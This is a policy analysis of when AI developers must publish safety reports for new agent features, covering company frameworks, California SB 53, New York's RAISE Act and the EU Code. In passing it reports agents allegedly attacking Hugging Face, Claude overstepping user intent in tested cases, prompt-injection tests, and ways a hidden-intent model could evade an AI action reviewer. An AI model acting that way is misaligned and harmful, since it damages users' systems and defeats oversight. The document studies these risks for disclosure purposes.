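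That works only if the company runs a new test. Anthropic's policy requires evaluation results for each model in a Risk Report, but it doesn't explicitly require new tests with the scaffolds and tools that customers now have. The October 2024 version came closer, calling for a comprehensive assessment after six months of accumulated "post-training enhancements", a term that Davidson and colleagues use for scaffolds and tools as well as fine-tuning.

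Periodic reports can also cover changes in how older models are deployed. A company may write nothing new about last year's model when it releases this year's, even though customers still use the old one with new tools. Anthropic must also report noteworthy changes, even temporary ones, to the safeguards it described in its last report, and explain how they affect overall risk. If it weakened a filter for two weeks and then restored it, a system card written before or after might not mention the change, but the next Risk Report should.

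Periodic reporting delays disclosure. If Anthropic published a report every six months and always used the full 30 days, a change made the day after a coverage date wouldn't have to appear for about seven months. The average delay would be four months if changes were spread evenly over the period. With a report every three months, the longest delay would be about four months and the average two and a half.

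Auto mode became the default on several of Anthropic's subscription plans on August 14. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) assesses models as of July 15, so it didn't have to cover the change. If the reports come every six months, the next one could arrive as late as February 2027, when many customers would have been using the new default for half a year. Anthropic's August study with paid testers gave customers some information, but it didn't assess catastrophic risk.

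The next report may not cover auto mode in much detail. The August report argues that misalignment is less likely to cause catastrophic harm through customers' use than through use inside Anthropic. If that is right, it makes sense to spend more pages on internal agents. But a customer deciding whether to let an agent edit files unsupervised would need another source.

Outside scrutiny takes even longer. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR also considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. It had seen a private version of the report and other internal data, so its review was better informed than most outsiders' could be. But the review came 113 days after the coverage date, and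 by then Anthropic had released several new models and made auto mode the starting mode on every plan.

More frequent reports would shorten the delay but could make the testing worse. Anthropic's policy once required a comprehensive assessment every three months. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had finished one round three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques such as best-of-N, in which a model produces several answers and the system picks the best. It extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. Anthropic thought the missing techniques were unlikely to have hidden much capability, but such tests would be poor evidence about a feature that runs many attempts in parallel.

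OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the Model Reports for its most capable models, but it allows more exceptions. It won't consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU Code. The exception for unchanged capabilities would cover many of the features that matter most here, such as access to live accounts or fewer approvals. An update for those features would then depend on OpenAI's separate promise to update the report when something undermines the basis for accepting the risk.

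The exception for upcoming models could apply often, since OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026 and GPT-5.5 in April. It saves OpenAI from updating a report shortly before replacing the model. But some customers stay on the old model and may keep receiving new features for it after the company has turned to the next system card.

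## When the law treats a changed product as needing a new report

The law now limits companies' discretion over these questions. California's SB 53 requires a public report when a developer releases a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model. New York will apply the same test from January 1, 2027, but neither state defines the phrase. The EU's Code of Practice makes it much clearer that new tools or extra computation can require an updated risk document. But that document goes to a regulator, and the public may see only a summary or nothing.

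### What California requires

*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* (reproduced on Public.Law) requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report gives basic facts, such as the model's release date, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large frontier developers (with more than $500 million in annual revenue) must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card containing all this counts as a transparency report. For a company like OpenAI or Anthropic, the practical question is therefore whether a new feature requires a new or updated system card.

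SB 53 largely lets companies decide when a changed product needs a new report. Subdivision (a)(6) requires each large developer to describe, in its published framework, how it determines that a model has been substantially modified and so needs a report, and the developer must comply with that framework. If a company's framework counted adding any tool that can spend money as a substantial modification, the company would have to publish a report each time it added one. Few companies have a reason to write anything so strict, and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has no separate test for substantial modification. A company that later narrows its definition does have to publish the new framework and justify any material change within 30 days.

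The phrase also leaves open which earlier version a company should use for comparison, though a framework could settle this in one sentence. Suppose a company makes ten small changes in a year. The tenth version may well differ substantially from the model in its last report, even if no version differs substantially from the one before it.

### Two readings of "substantially modified"

The Act's definitions, reproduced in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), contain support for both a narrow and a broad reading of what it means to modify a model. On the narrow reading, a developer modifies a model only by changing the trained network, normally through more training. On the broad reading, the model is a whole working system, so new tools or permissions can modify it too.

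| Term | Relevant wording | Reading it supports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Artificial intelligence model | An "engineered or machine-based system" that varies in its level of autonomy | Broad |
| Model weight | A numerical parameter "in a frontier model" that "helps determine" its outputs | Broad, but weakly |
| Frontier model | A foundation model "trained using" more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Narrow |
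| Computing total for a frontier model | Includes "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" | Narrow |
| Deploy | To make a model available for uses that include "combination with other software" | Narrow |
| Catastrophic risk | Includes some harmful conduct only if it has "no meaningful human oversight" | Broad, as a matter of purpose |

The argument for the broad reading starts with the first row. A file of weights has no level of autonomy until software runs it, and an autonomy mode changes that level directly. The definition of a weight also implies that a model contains more than weights. But the drafters may not have intended either point. A 2024 California law had already used almost the same words to define "artificial intelligence" in general, so the drafters may have copied standard wording without considering scaffolds.

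More of the Act's detailed wording supports the narrow reading. Training applies to networks and not to permission settings. The Act's list of fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications" is for counting the computation spent on a model, and changing a permission uses almost none. Courts also often interpret a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the specific items before it, which here are both kinds of training.

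The definition of "deploy" also supports the narrow reading, because a developer can combine a model with other software only if the two are separate. Nothing in the Act distinguishes the developer's software from anyone else's. It is still possible, as a defender of the broad reading could argue, that "other software" means a customer's own programs and that Claude Code is part of the system Anthropic supplies.

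The word "deploy" also limits the broad reading, because it means making a model available to a third party. Giving a company's internal agents more autonomy therefore wouldn't require a public report. Instead, the developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. Giving outsiders a model mainly so that they can evaluate it isn't deployment either, so a test preview might need no report until the company opens it for ordinary use. Opening an existing product to more customers probably wouldn't require a new report on either reading, since nobody has modified anything.

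The definition of catastrophic risk gives the broad reading its best argument. The Act covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, if the model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
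- evades the control of its developer or user

If a person properly reviews each transfer made by an agent that moves money between accounts, a theft by the agent would fall outside the second item, but it would fall within that item if the company then removed the review, even with the model's weights unchanged. It would be strange for a law to require an assessment of that risk at launch but no public update when the company removes the oversight that the assessment relied on.

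The same definition also gives some support to the narrow reading. It excludes harm from a model "in combination with other software" if the model didn't materially contribute, which again treats the model and the software as separate. But this exclusion concerns which harms count, and the definition still covers harms to which a scaffold and a model both contributed. A developer's original assessment should therefore consider foreseeable scaffolds, even if adding one later doesn't require another report.

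The narrow reading fits the law's wording better, though the broad reading better serves its purpose. A court that began with the wording would probably side with a company that had added a tool without publishing a report. That result would be awkward where fine-tuning and a scaffold produce much the same product, as they can with web browsing, because only the fine-tuning could require a report. A company can adopt the broad reading in its own framework, but it would then have to follow it.

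### Changes that other companies make

SB 53 requires frontier developers to report, and a company becomes one only by training, or starting to train, a frontier model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations of its own. PSI, for example, wouldn't qualify by building its research system around an Anthropic model.

A company that fine-tunes someone else's model would usually fall below the threshold as well. If the original training took 10²⁶ operations, which is the threshold, and the fine-tuning took 1% of that, the second company would have used only 10²⁴. It could remove the model's refusals, connect the model to a network and sell the result without being required to produce a transparency report under California law.

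The original developer isn't clearly required to produce a new report either, because it hasn't deployed the modified version. It must assess foreseeable and material risks from others' use of its model, but it normally summarises that assessment only when it releases something itself. The Act therefore leaves a gap in disclosure when the most capable or least supervised system belongs to a customer.

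### Enforcing an undefined phrase

SB 53 allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation against large developers, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for them. Violations include failing to publish a required report and failing to follow the company's own framework. The maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, so bad publicity might matter more.

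Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law gives the state no systematic way to verify compliance. The group, which campaigns for AI regulation, expects enforcement to depend on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. This is less of a problem for features than for secret research, since anyone can see when a company launches a feature, but outsiders still don't know whether the company's internal tests found that the risk had changed.

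It is also unclear who could define "substantially modified". According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, earlier drafts let the Attorney General make rules about which models and developers the law covers. The legislature removed that power, as a committee analysis by the California State Assembly confirms. Starting by January 1, 2027, the state's Department of Technology will instead recommend annual updates to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". "Substantially modified" isn't one of these terms, so a binding definition would have to come from the legislature or a court.

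*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a November report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists the level of detail in company frameworks among the choices California makes as it begins to implement the law. That choice matters a great deal here because a promise to use "expert judgement" about modifications would be almost impossible to enforce, while a list of specific tools or test results would give the Attorney General something to check.

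California's largest dispute with an AI developer so far involves a different part of the law. On November 16, the state sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state alleges that about 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked the platform over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The front page of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The agents were running on experimental models in OpenAI's research environment, so the attack itself raises no question about modified versions of released products. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports OpenAI's response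 that the suit appears to single it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified.

The case could still matter for features, because unfair competition law doesn't depend on whether the model was modified. It bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state alleges that OpenAI's promises about safety were deceptive. If a company removed a safeguard but left a system card describing it online, the Attorney General could try a similar argument without having to interpret "substantially modified". SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements, but only about catastrophic risk or, for large developers, compliance with their frameworks, and it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

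Unfair competition law allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation for each defendant. A court that found 400 violations could therefore impose $1 million on one defendant, which is the maximum for a single violation of SB 53.

### New York's version

New York's RAISE Act uses the same trigger and nearly the same definitions. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 and, on March 27, 2026, signed amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The final wording is in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the act applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state. Any large company that sells its models across the United States will probably have to comply.

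A small difference in wording between California and New York law could matter for deployment features. California requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" a list of subjects, including deciding when a model is substantially modified. New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" them. A vague sentence that satisfies California might therefore fail in New York, so a company that wanted one framework for both states would have to write the more detailed version.

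New York's amended act gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad rulemaking and enforcement authority, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). If that authority extends to the reporting trigger, the department could issue a rule on whether new tools or fewer approvals can count as modifications. Such a rule looks like the quickest way to get an official American definition, which other states might copy.

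The state is already preparing to enforce the law. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that an office in the department opened registration for large developers on November 10, and that the Attorney General announced an enforcement unit a week later. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A company that repeatedly launched features without required reports would therefore risk larger penalties in New York than in California. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two.

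### Federal law

The federal government could override these state rules before anyone has tested them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an executive order, signed by President Trump in December 2025, that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard". The order doesn't repeal any state law, and overriding one would take a successful court challenge or an act of Congress.

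The federal statute that Anthropic has called for might not be clearer, because it would use almost the same words as California's law. If Congress adopted those words without defining them, the same uncertainty would apply nationwide. If it also overrode the state laws, New York's regulator would lose its chance to define them. To cover deployment features, a federal bill would need to define "model" to include the tools, permissions and safeguards around the weights, or require an update whenever the published account of risk stops being accurate.

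### The EU Code and versions of a model

The EU has come close to the second of these approaches. The Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the EU AI Act, and its *Safety & Security Chapter* covers the most advanced models. A company that signs must explain to the EU AI Office, in its Model Report, why it considers a model's systemic risks acceptable. If that explanation stops being convincing, the company must update the report, even if it hasn't changed the weights.

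The chapter formally applies to models, not systems, but under its glossary one model can have many versions, including "versions with access to different tools" and versions with different safeguards. Adding a terminal to a chat model therefore creates another version under the Code. The Model Report must describe the versions on sale and how their risks and safeguards differ. This requirement would cover a Pro setting more clearly than either state law does, especially if Pro is the company's most capable version.

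The chapter also lists possible sources of systemic risk, including access to tools and computing power, the level of human oversight, the number of users, and interactions with other AI systems. Memory isn't named, but the list gives only examples.

Systemic risk is still a narrow category. The chapter lists four risks that every signatory must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Other risks count as systemic only if they come specifically from the most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely. An email agent that let attackers read millions of people's messages might qualify, but a coding agent that deleted one customer's files wouldn't.

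### Small tests and full updates

Signatories to the Code must keep assessing a model throughout its life. Under Measure 1.2, they run quick tests at "trigger points" that they choose and justify in their frameworks. The Code's examples define these points by user access, inference compute or affordances, as well as by time or training compute. A company could therefore run a short set of tests whenever an agent gains access to a new kind of account, but the Code doesn't require this trigger.

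A full assessment is necessary when the conditions in Measure 7.6 apply. A company must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its justification for accepting the risks. One example is a material change in the model's capabilities, propensities or affordances through "access to additional tools, or increase in inference compute". Other examples include serious incidents and material changes in how people use the model or integrate it into other systems.

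The change must be material, so a new typeface guide for web pages wouldn't qualify. A company can also argue that its justification still holds because it tested the model with equivalent tools before release. The Code supports this argument. It requires signatories to match their original tests to the scaffolds and tools they expect people to use, including planned integrations, and it doesn't require them to repeat parts of an assessment that are still appropriate. But the argument works only if the earlier tests included something like the new feature.

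The Code requires every Model Report to list the conditions under which its reasoning would fail, and OpenAI's commitment to document those conditions comes from this requirement. If one of them occurs, that is another trigger for an update, and it is easier to apply.

The deadline depends on what caused the problem.

| What has happened | When the company must finish the update |
| --- | --- |
| The company deliberately changed the model in a way that requires an update | Before it puts the change on the market |
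| Something else undermined the justification, such as an incident or an outside integration | Within a reasonable time after it learns of the grounds |
| The model is among its most capable on the market, even if nothing else has triggered an update | At least every six months, with exceptions |

The first row matters most for a company's own features. The glossary treats a model with different tools as a different version, so a tool that the company adds itself is better described as a deliberate change to the model than as a change only to its "integrations". A company might argue the latter to get the more relaxed deadline. The second row covers outside scaffolds that the developer learns about later, which SB 53 largely leaves out.

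Finishing an update before launch could take four weeks or more, because the chapter describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most tests of systemic risk. That delay gives a team that built a feature in two weeks a strong incentive to decide that the change isn't material. It is also a reason to test likely features in advance.

Customers could be using a feature for several weeks before the AI Office receives the full updated report, even though the company must finish it before launch. The company has five business days after approving the report to share it, and can delay by up to 15 business days to avoid holding up a launch if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. If it delays, it must immediately send an interim report that includes its reasons for accepting the risks.

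### The six-month rule and "similarly safe" models

The six-month rule has the three exceptions that OpenAI repeats in its framework, and any one of them is enough to exempt a company. But the Code's exception for unchanged models is narrower than OpenAI's, because it requires the model's propensities and affordances to be unchanged as well as its capabilities. A new tool can change a model's affordances without improving any test score, so a company that had added one couldn't rely on this exception under the Code.

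Another exception applies if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model on every systemic risk that the company has identified. The reference model must normally have been through a full assessment, with a report to the AI Office. Appendix 2.2 then sets three conditions:

- The company doesn't foresee a materially different way in which the model could cause the harm.
- The model scores no higher on quick tests of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
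- The company knows of no difference in capabilities, propensities or safeguards that could materially increase the risk, and has no other reason to think that the risk is higher.

If the reference model is an agent that asks before acting and the new version acts without asking, their benchmark scores might be identical, so the new version could easily meet the second condition. It might fail the other two, because human approval was a safeguard and removing it could create a new way for the agent to cause harm. The second condition would be harder to meet for a Pro setting. GPT-5.5 Pro scored almost seven points higher than the standard setting in biochemistry, so OpenAI would have to show that the gain didn't materially increase the risk.

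A model that passes is also exempt from the requirements for outside evaluation and a published summary. The main rule in Measure 7.6 still applies, so the company must update its report if a feature materially undermines the original justification.

### What the public sees

Signatories send their Model Reports to the AI Office, normally without redactions. Measure 10.2 separately requires them to publish summaries of their reports and updates "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They can remove commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. The summaries must include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and the safeguards.

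Measure 10.2 doesn't specify who decides whether publication is necessary, and it sets no deadline. A company could argue that the AI Office has the full report, so nobody else needs a summary. Critics could reply that outsiders often help assess risks, as the researchers who tested GPT-5.2 Pro tried to do. Both arguments are plausible, so a feature could require a full assessment and an updated report that the public never sees. SB 53 has the opposite weakness. Any report it requires must be public, but it may not require one for a feature.

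The Code does give outsiders another way to learn about features. Measure 3.5 requires signatories to give enough independent evaluators free access to a model's most capable version on the market, unless the model counts as similarly safe or safer. If Pro was the strongest version on a biological risk, the evaluators should get Pro. A company can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days except in unusual cases.

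### Signatories and enforcement

The Commission's list of signatories, published in August 2025, included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign the Code. Meta still has to comply with the AI Act, but it hasn't promised to do so through Measure 7.6. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) mentions a much larger group, of more than 180 organisations, that signed a different code about labelling AI-generated content.

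Signing the Code matters more now that the EU can enforce the underlying law. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, 3% would be €600 million, compared with $1 million in California. The AI Office enforces the AI Act, not the voluntary Code, but a company that uses the Code to demonstrate compliance would have a weaker case if it had skipped an update.

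The AI Office began by collecting information, sending its first formal requests to model providers on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Some politicians want it to be more active. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, quotes Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, as complaining that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post. No regulator in Europe or the United States is known to have penalised a company for failing to report on a feature added to an unchanged model.

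Information requests may be useful in these disputes. Signatories must keep records of the key decisions in their risk assessments and of how their models fit into larger systems, and must give these records to the AI Office on request. An official could therefore ask why a company decided that a new autonomy mode didn't undermine its Model Report, even if the company had never sent an update.

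## What companies have published when launching features

Company frameworks and laws let developers launch many features without a public safety document, so much of what developers have published is voluntary. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published blog posts with test results for features in which an AI reviewer, instead of a person, approves an agent's actions. Full system cards have mostly come with new weights. For some features, the easiest risk information to find is a few sentences in a product announcement or on a help page.

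### Launches that came with new weights

The ChatGPT agent card of July 17, 2025 covers the product as well as the model. OpenAI measured whether the agent followed instructions hidden in web pages, whether it asked before acting, and whether it refused high-stakes financial tasks such as transferring money between accounts. The card reports that the agent refused those financial tasks 89% of the time, a worse result than the 98% for OpenAI's older product, the o3 version of Operator. Testers also ran eight tasks by hand in which the agent could easily have leaked private data. It passed all eight, but an agent that leaked data on one task in ten would still pass all eight about 43% of the time.

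All of this concerned a new model, and the two products that ChatGPT agent combined aren't clear examples of unchanged models either. In the same card, OpenAI refers to "the deep research model" and gives separate results for versions of Operator built on GPT-4o and o3. OpenAI had trained Operator to ask for consent, so it was more than an ordinary chat model with a browser. Operator also kept its name when OpenAI changed the underlying model. The name "Codex" is also ambiguous, because the coding product has run on several models, including one called GPT-5.3-Codex. A safety document with "Codex" in its title could be about new weights, new software or both.

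By March 2026, OpenAI was reporting tests of some product features in the system cards for its general models. In the card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, it reported how often the model asked for confirmation while operating a computer, and how well it resisted attacks through connectors, which link a chatbot to services such as email. OpenAI also disclosed that the attack tests came from the same data it had used in training, so a good score didn't show that the model could resist new attacks.

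OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work together with a new model. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) introduced it on July 9 as an agent that acts across a user's apps and files and can work for hours. It ran on GPT-5.6, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT Work to automate workplace tasks as AI race intensifies*, and OpenAI published the GPT-5.6 card the same day. Customers could learn a good deal from the card about the underlying model, including how it handled connectors and whether it overwrote people's work.

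| Launch | Date | Safety document | Tests that bear on the feature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI: ChatGPT agent | July 17, 2025 | System card, same day | Browser attacks, confirmations, financial tasks, private data |
| Google: Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 2025 | Model card | Deep Think's own scores beside those of 2.5 Pro |
| OpenAI: GPT-5.4 Thinking, with computer use | March 5, 2026 | System card, same day | Confirmations, connector attacks, accidental data loss |
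| OpenAI: ChatGPT Work, on GPT-5.6 | July 9, 2026 | Model's system card, same day, with results added on August 3 | Connector attacks, confirmations, accidental data loss |

Later in the year, updated models reached existing products at different times. OpenAI published its card for the August versions of GPT-5.6 on the day it released them, but ChatGPT Work and Codex stayed on the July versions. Someone who used ordinary ChatGPT and ChatGPT Work on the same day therefore needed two cards to look up the models they had used.

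In October, OpenAI's *GPT-6.1 Terra in ChatGPT Work, Codex, and the API* (2026) announced another new model for the same agents, and OpenAI published an addendum about Terra to the GPT-6 Astra card. OpenAI seems to publish a card or an addendum fairly reliably when it puts a new model into an existing agent, but disclosure has varied much more for new agents built around existing models.

### Features added to existing models

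Auto mode in Claude Code has the fullest public record of any feature considered here. Anthropic launched it on March 24, 2026 as a preview for customers on the Team plan, then published test results in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A Japanese translation, listed as Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), dates the original to March 25.

Anthropic had tested the reviewing system on 10,000 real actions from its own staff's sessions, 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to go beyond what the user wanted, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. It reported that the reviewer missed 17% of the 52 real cases, or about nine, and warned against replacing careful human review with auto mode on high-stakes infrastructure. For the underlying tendency to overstep, it referred readers to the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, which describes how the model misbehaves. The post adds how often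 the feature would catch that misbehavior.

Anthropic then widened access in three steps. On July 10, it added a line to the March announcement stating that auto mode was available to all Claude Code users. On August 7, it announced that auto mode would become the default on several plans from August 14 (Hightower, 2026). On September 28, it extended the default to every plan and announced the change in one line of release notes.

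The August announcement included new evidence from ordinary use as well as the study with paid testers. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 (such as overwriting a scratch file) to 10 (such as leaking a company's entire source code). Anthropic concluded that auto mode led to fewer harmful actions than manual approval. This evidence is useful but weaker than an experiment, because people who choose auto mode may give the agent different work, and the safety systems may not flag both modes equally often.

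OpenAI released a similar feature for Codex, called Auto-review, in the week of April 20. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026), published on April 30, reports OpenAI's tests. OpenAI built this new safeguard by using GPT-5.4 Thinking, a model it had released in March, as the reviewer on a low reasoning setting. The tests covered harmless actions from real internal use and artificial examples of dangerous ones. The post also describes cases in which testers misled the reviewer.

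Other launches are harder to assess. Claude Code gained built-in computer use in the same week as auto mode, and Anthropic's digest of product changes, *Week 13 · March 23–27, 2026* (2026), lists the two beside a transcript search and a tool for Windows. In April, OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) announced agents that a team can share and that keep running in the cloud while everyone is away. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 30 agent products for *The 2025 AI Agent Index* and found no safety evaluation specific to Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent from the search company Perplexity.

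In the next table, "unknown" means only that the answer isn't established. It doesn't mean that a test or document is missing.

| Date | Feature | Weights | Public document | New test of the feature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | Perplexity: Comet browser agent | Unknown | Research on resisting prompt injection | None found by Staufer and colleagues |
| October 21, 2025 | OpenAI: ChatGPT Atlas browser | Not stated | Launch post, same day, citing the July card | No results in the post |
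| March 24, 2026 | Anthropic: auto mode preview | Existing | Launch post, then an engineering post a day later | Yes |
| March 23–27, 2026 | Anthropic: computer use in Claude Code | Unknown | Weekly digest | Unknown |
| April 20–26, 2026 | OpenAI: Auto-review in Codex | Existing reviewing model | Research post, about a week later | Yes |
| April 22, 2026 | OpenAI: workspace agents | Unknown | Launch post | Unknown |
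| August 14, 2026 | Anthropic: auto mode as default on several plans | Existing | Product post, a week earlier | Yes |
| September 2026 | OpenAI: "dots", always-on agents | Existing (GPT-6 Astra) | Appendix to the model's system card | Unknown |
| September 28, 2026 | Anthropic: auto mode as default on every plan | Existing, alongside a new model | One line of release notes | No results in that line |

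These launches aren't a random sample, so we can't use them to estimate what share of features get a safety document. But they show that developers can test a feature on existing models and publish the results within days. All three clear examples involve automatic approval. One possible reason is that a company selling an automatic reviewer has to persuade customers that the reviewer works, and test results help, whereas an email connection is useful whether or not anyone publishes its failure rate.

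The dots appendix is the closest OpenAI has come to treating a feature the way it treats a model. It could be easy to miss, because OpenAI's safety page recently listed eight documents, all named after models or model updates. A reader looking there for an agent product would have to know which model it runs on.

### How long the results took to appear

For the features with clear test results, companies published the results between a week before the change took effect and about a week after it. That is much sooner than they would appear in a periodic risk report. A week's delay still matters for a feature that acts on people's files, because early users have to decide whether to turn it on without seeing the results.

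A company that publishes test results late may still have run the tests before launch. Trębacz and colleagues wrote that OpenAI wanted clear evaluations before it used Auto-review internally, and they tested its approvals on Codex sessions from March. OpenAI published none of this work in the first few days after the April launch, even though it had already done at least some of it.

Anthropic also made a strong public claim about safety a few weeks before it published its August results. In an interview at a conference in July, Cat Wu of the Claude Code team told the programmer Simon Willison that Anthropic would publish evaluations "in the coming weeks" and that it had "pretty much mitigated every attack". The March results were already available, but they were less favorable than her description.

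Some evidence can't exist at launch. Anthropic could examine real auto mode sessions from May and June only because customers had been using the preview since March. A preview is a sensible way to collect this evidence if the company publishes what it learns before it widens access. Anthropic did this when it changed the default in August, 136 days after the first launch, but it had already opened auto mode to all users in July, before it published the study.

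System cards can also change after publication. On April 24, 50 days after publishing the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI revised the part about monitoring the model's reasoning. It updated the GPT-5.6 card after 25 days, and that update matters more for agents. On launch day, OpenAI reported that Sol had resisted essentially every known attack in its connector test. On August 3, it added results from GPT-Red, a model it had trained to discover new attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported that attacks arriving through tools and outside content succeeded more often than those typed directly into a chat.

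Someone deciding on July 10 whether to connect ChatGPT Work to a company inbox would therefore have seen a nearly perfect score in the card. A month later, the same card included less reassuring information. OpenAI dated the addition, which makes the change easy to trace, but a customer who had read the card at launch would still have needed a reason to open it again.

### Atlas and the card it cites

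ChatGPT Atlas shows how much can change between a system card and a product that relies on it. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) announced a web browser in which ChatGPT could open pages, click and fill shopping carts for the user. Its short section on risk describes several new safeguards, warns that hidden instructions could lead the agent to steal data, and refers to the ChatGPT agent card, published 96 days earlier, for OpenAI's work against such attacks.

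| | ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Agent mode in Atlas, October 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where it browses | On a virtual computer that OpenAI hosts | In the user's own browser |
| Code | A terminal with limited network access | Can't run code in the browser |
| Downloads | Images and certain datasets, through the terminal | None |
| Accounts | Sites the user logs in to on the virtual computer, and connectors | Sites where the user is already logged in, with a logged-out option |
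| Memory | Off, to protect it from attackers | Optional memories of sites the user visits |
| Supervision | Pauses on sensitive sites if the user looks away | Pauses on certain sensitive sites to make sure the user is watching |

Atlas was safer in some ways, because its agent couldn't run code or download files and so had fewer ways to damage a computer. But the agent also worked next to the user's browsing history and open accounts, and OpenAI described access to them as a source of new risks. OpenAI announced no test results for this new arrangement. It mentioned thousands of hours of attempts to attack its agent but cited the July card for them, so readers can't tell how many of those hours, if any, involved Atlas.

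The clearest mismatch involves memory. In July, OpenAI listed the absence of memory as one of its protections against prompt injection. In October, it built ChatGPT's memory into Atlas and added a second kind that stores details from the pages a user visits. OpenAI didn't explain in the announcement whether the agent could read either kind while working on a website. If it could, OpenAI was referring readers to a July card that described a protection it had since removed.

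The announcement also doesn't specify whether Atlas used the model from the July card. OpenAI wrote that it had made the agent faster, which could mean new weights, better software or both. One sentence naming the model would have shown readers how much of the older evidence still applied.

The limits that OpenAI did announce were also temporary. OpenAI said on a help page that Atlas would stop working on August 9, 2026, and that its browsing features were moving into ChatGPT and Codex. The replacement supports downloads, which the agent in Atlas couldn't make. OpenAI may have added other protections to compensate. But the people most likely to read that page were Atlas users looking for how to save their bookmarks, and they would have realised that a safeguard had changed only if they remembered the earlier announcement.

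### Risks described on help pages

Companies sometimes disclose a feature's limits in their help pages. OpenAI's Codex documentation lists three for Auto-review: the reviewer sees only requests to cross a boundary, it can make mistakes, especially when someone is trying to fool it, and it should add to other protections rather than replace them. The page refers readers to the research post for test results.

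The help page gives a practical warning about the first limit, and the research post lets readers judge how much it matters. Codex normally works inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer where it can edit certain files but can't reach the network. In OpenAI's example from internal use, 9,280 of every 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox, and the reviewer saw only the other 720. Trębacz and colleagues also explained that a model hiding its intentions could do harm inside the sandbox, where the reviewer would never see it, or could write a request that looked innocent.

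In a separate post about its own use of Codex, OpenAI describes how the sandbox and the approval rules work together. The description can help a security team configure Codex, but it doesn't show how often these safeguards fail.

When auto mode launched, Anthropic's documentation similarly warned that the reviewer might allow some risky actions if the user's intent was unclear or if Claude lacked information about its surroundings. Willison quoted this warning the same day and also found that the published list of actions auto mode permits by default included installing whatever software packages a project asks for. If a project doesn't specify exact versions, an attacker who takes over a package can get malicious code installed this way. Willison noted that such an attack had come to light that morning.

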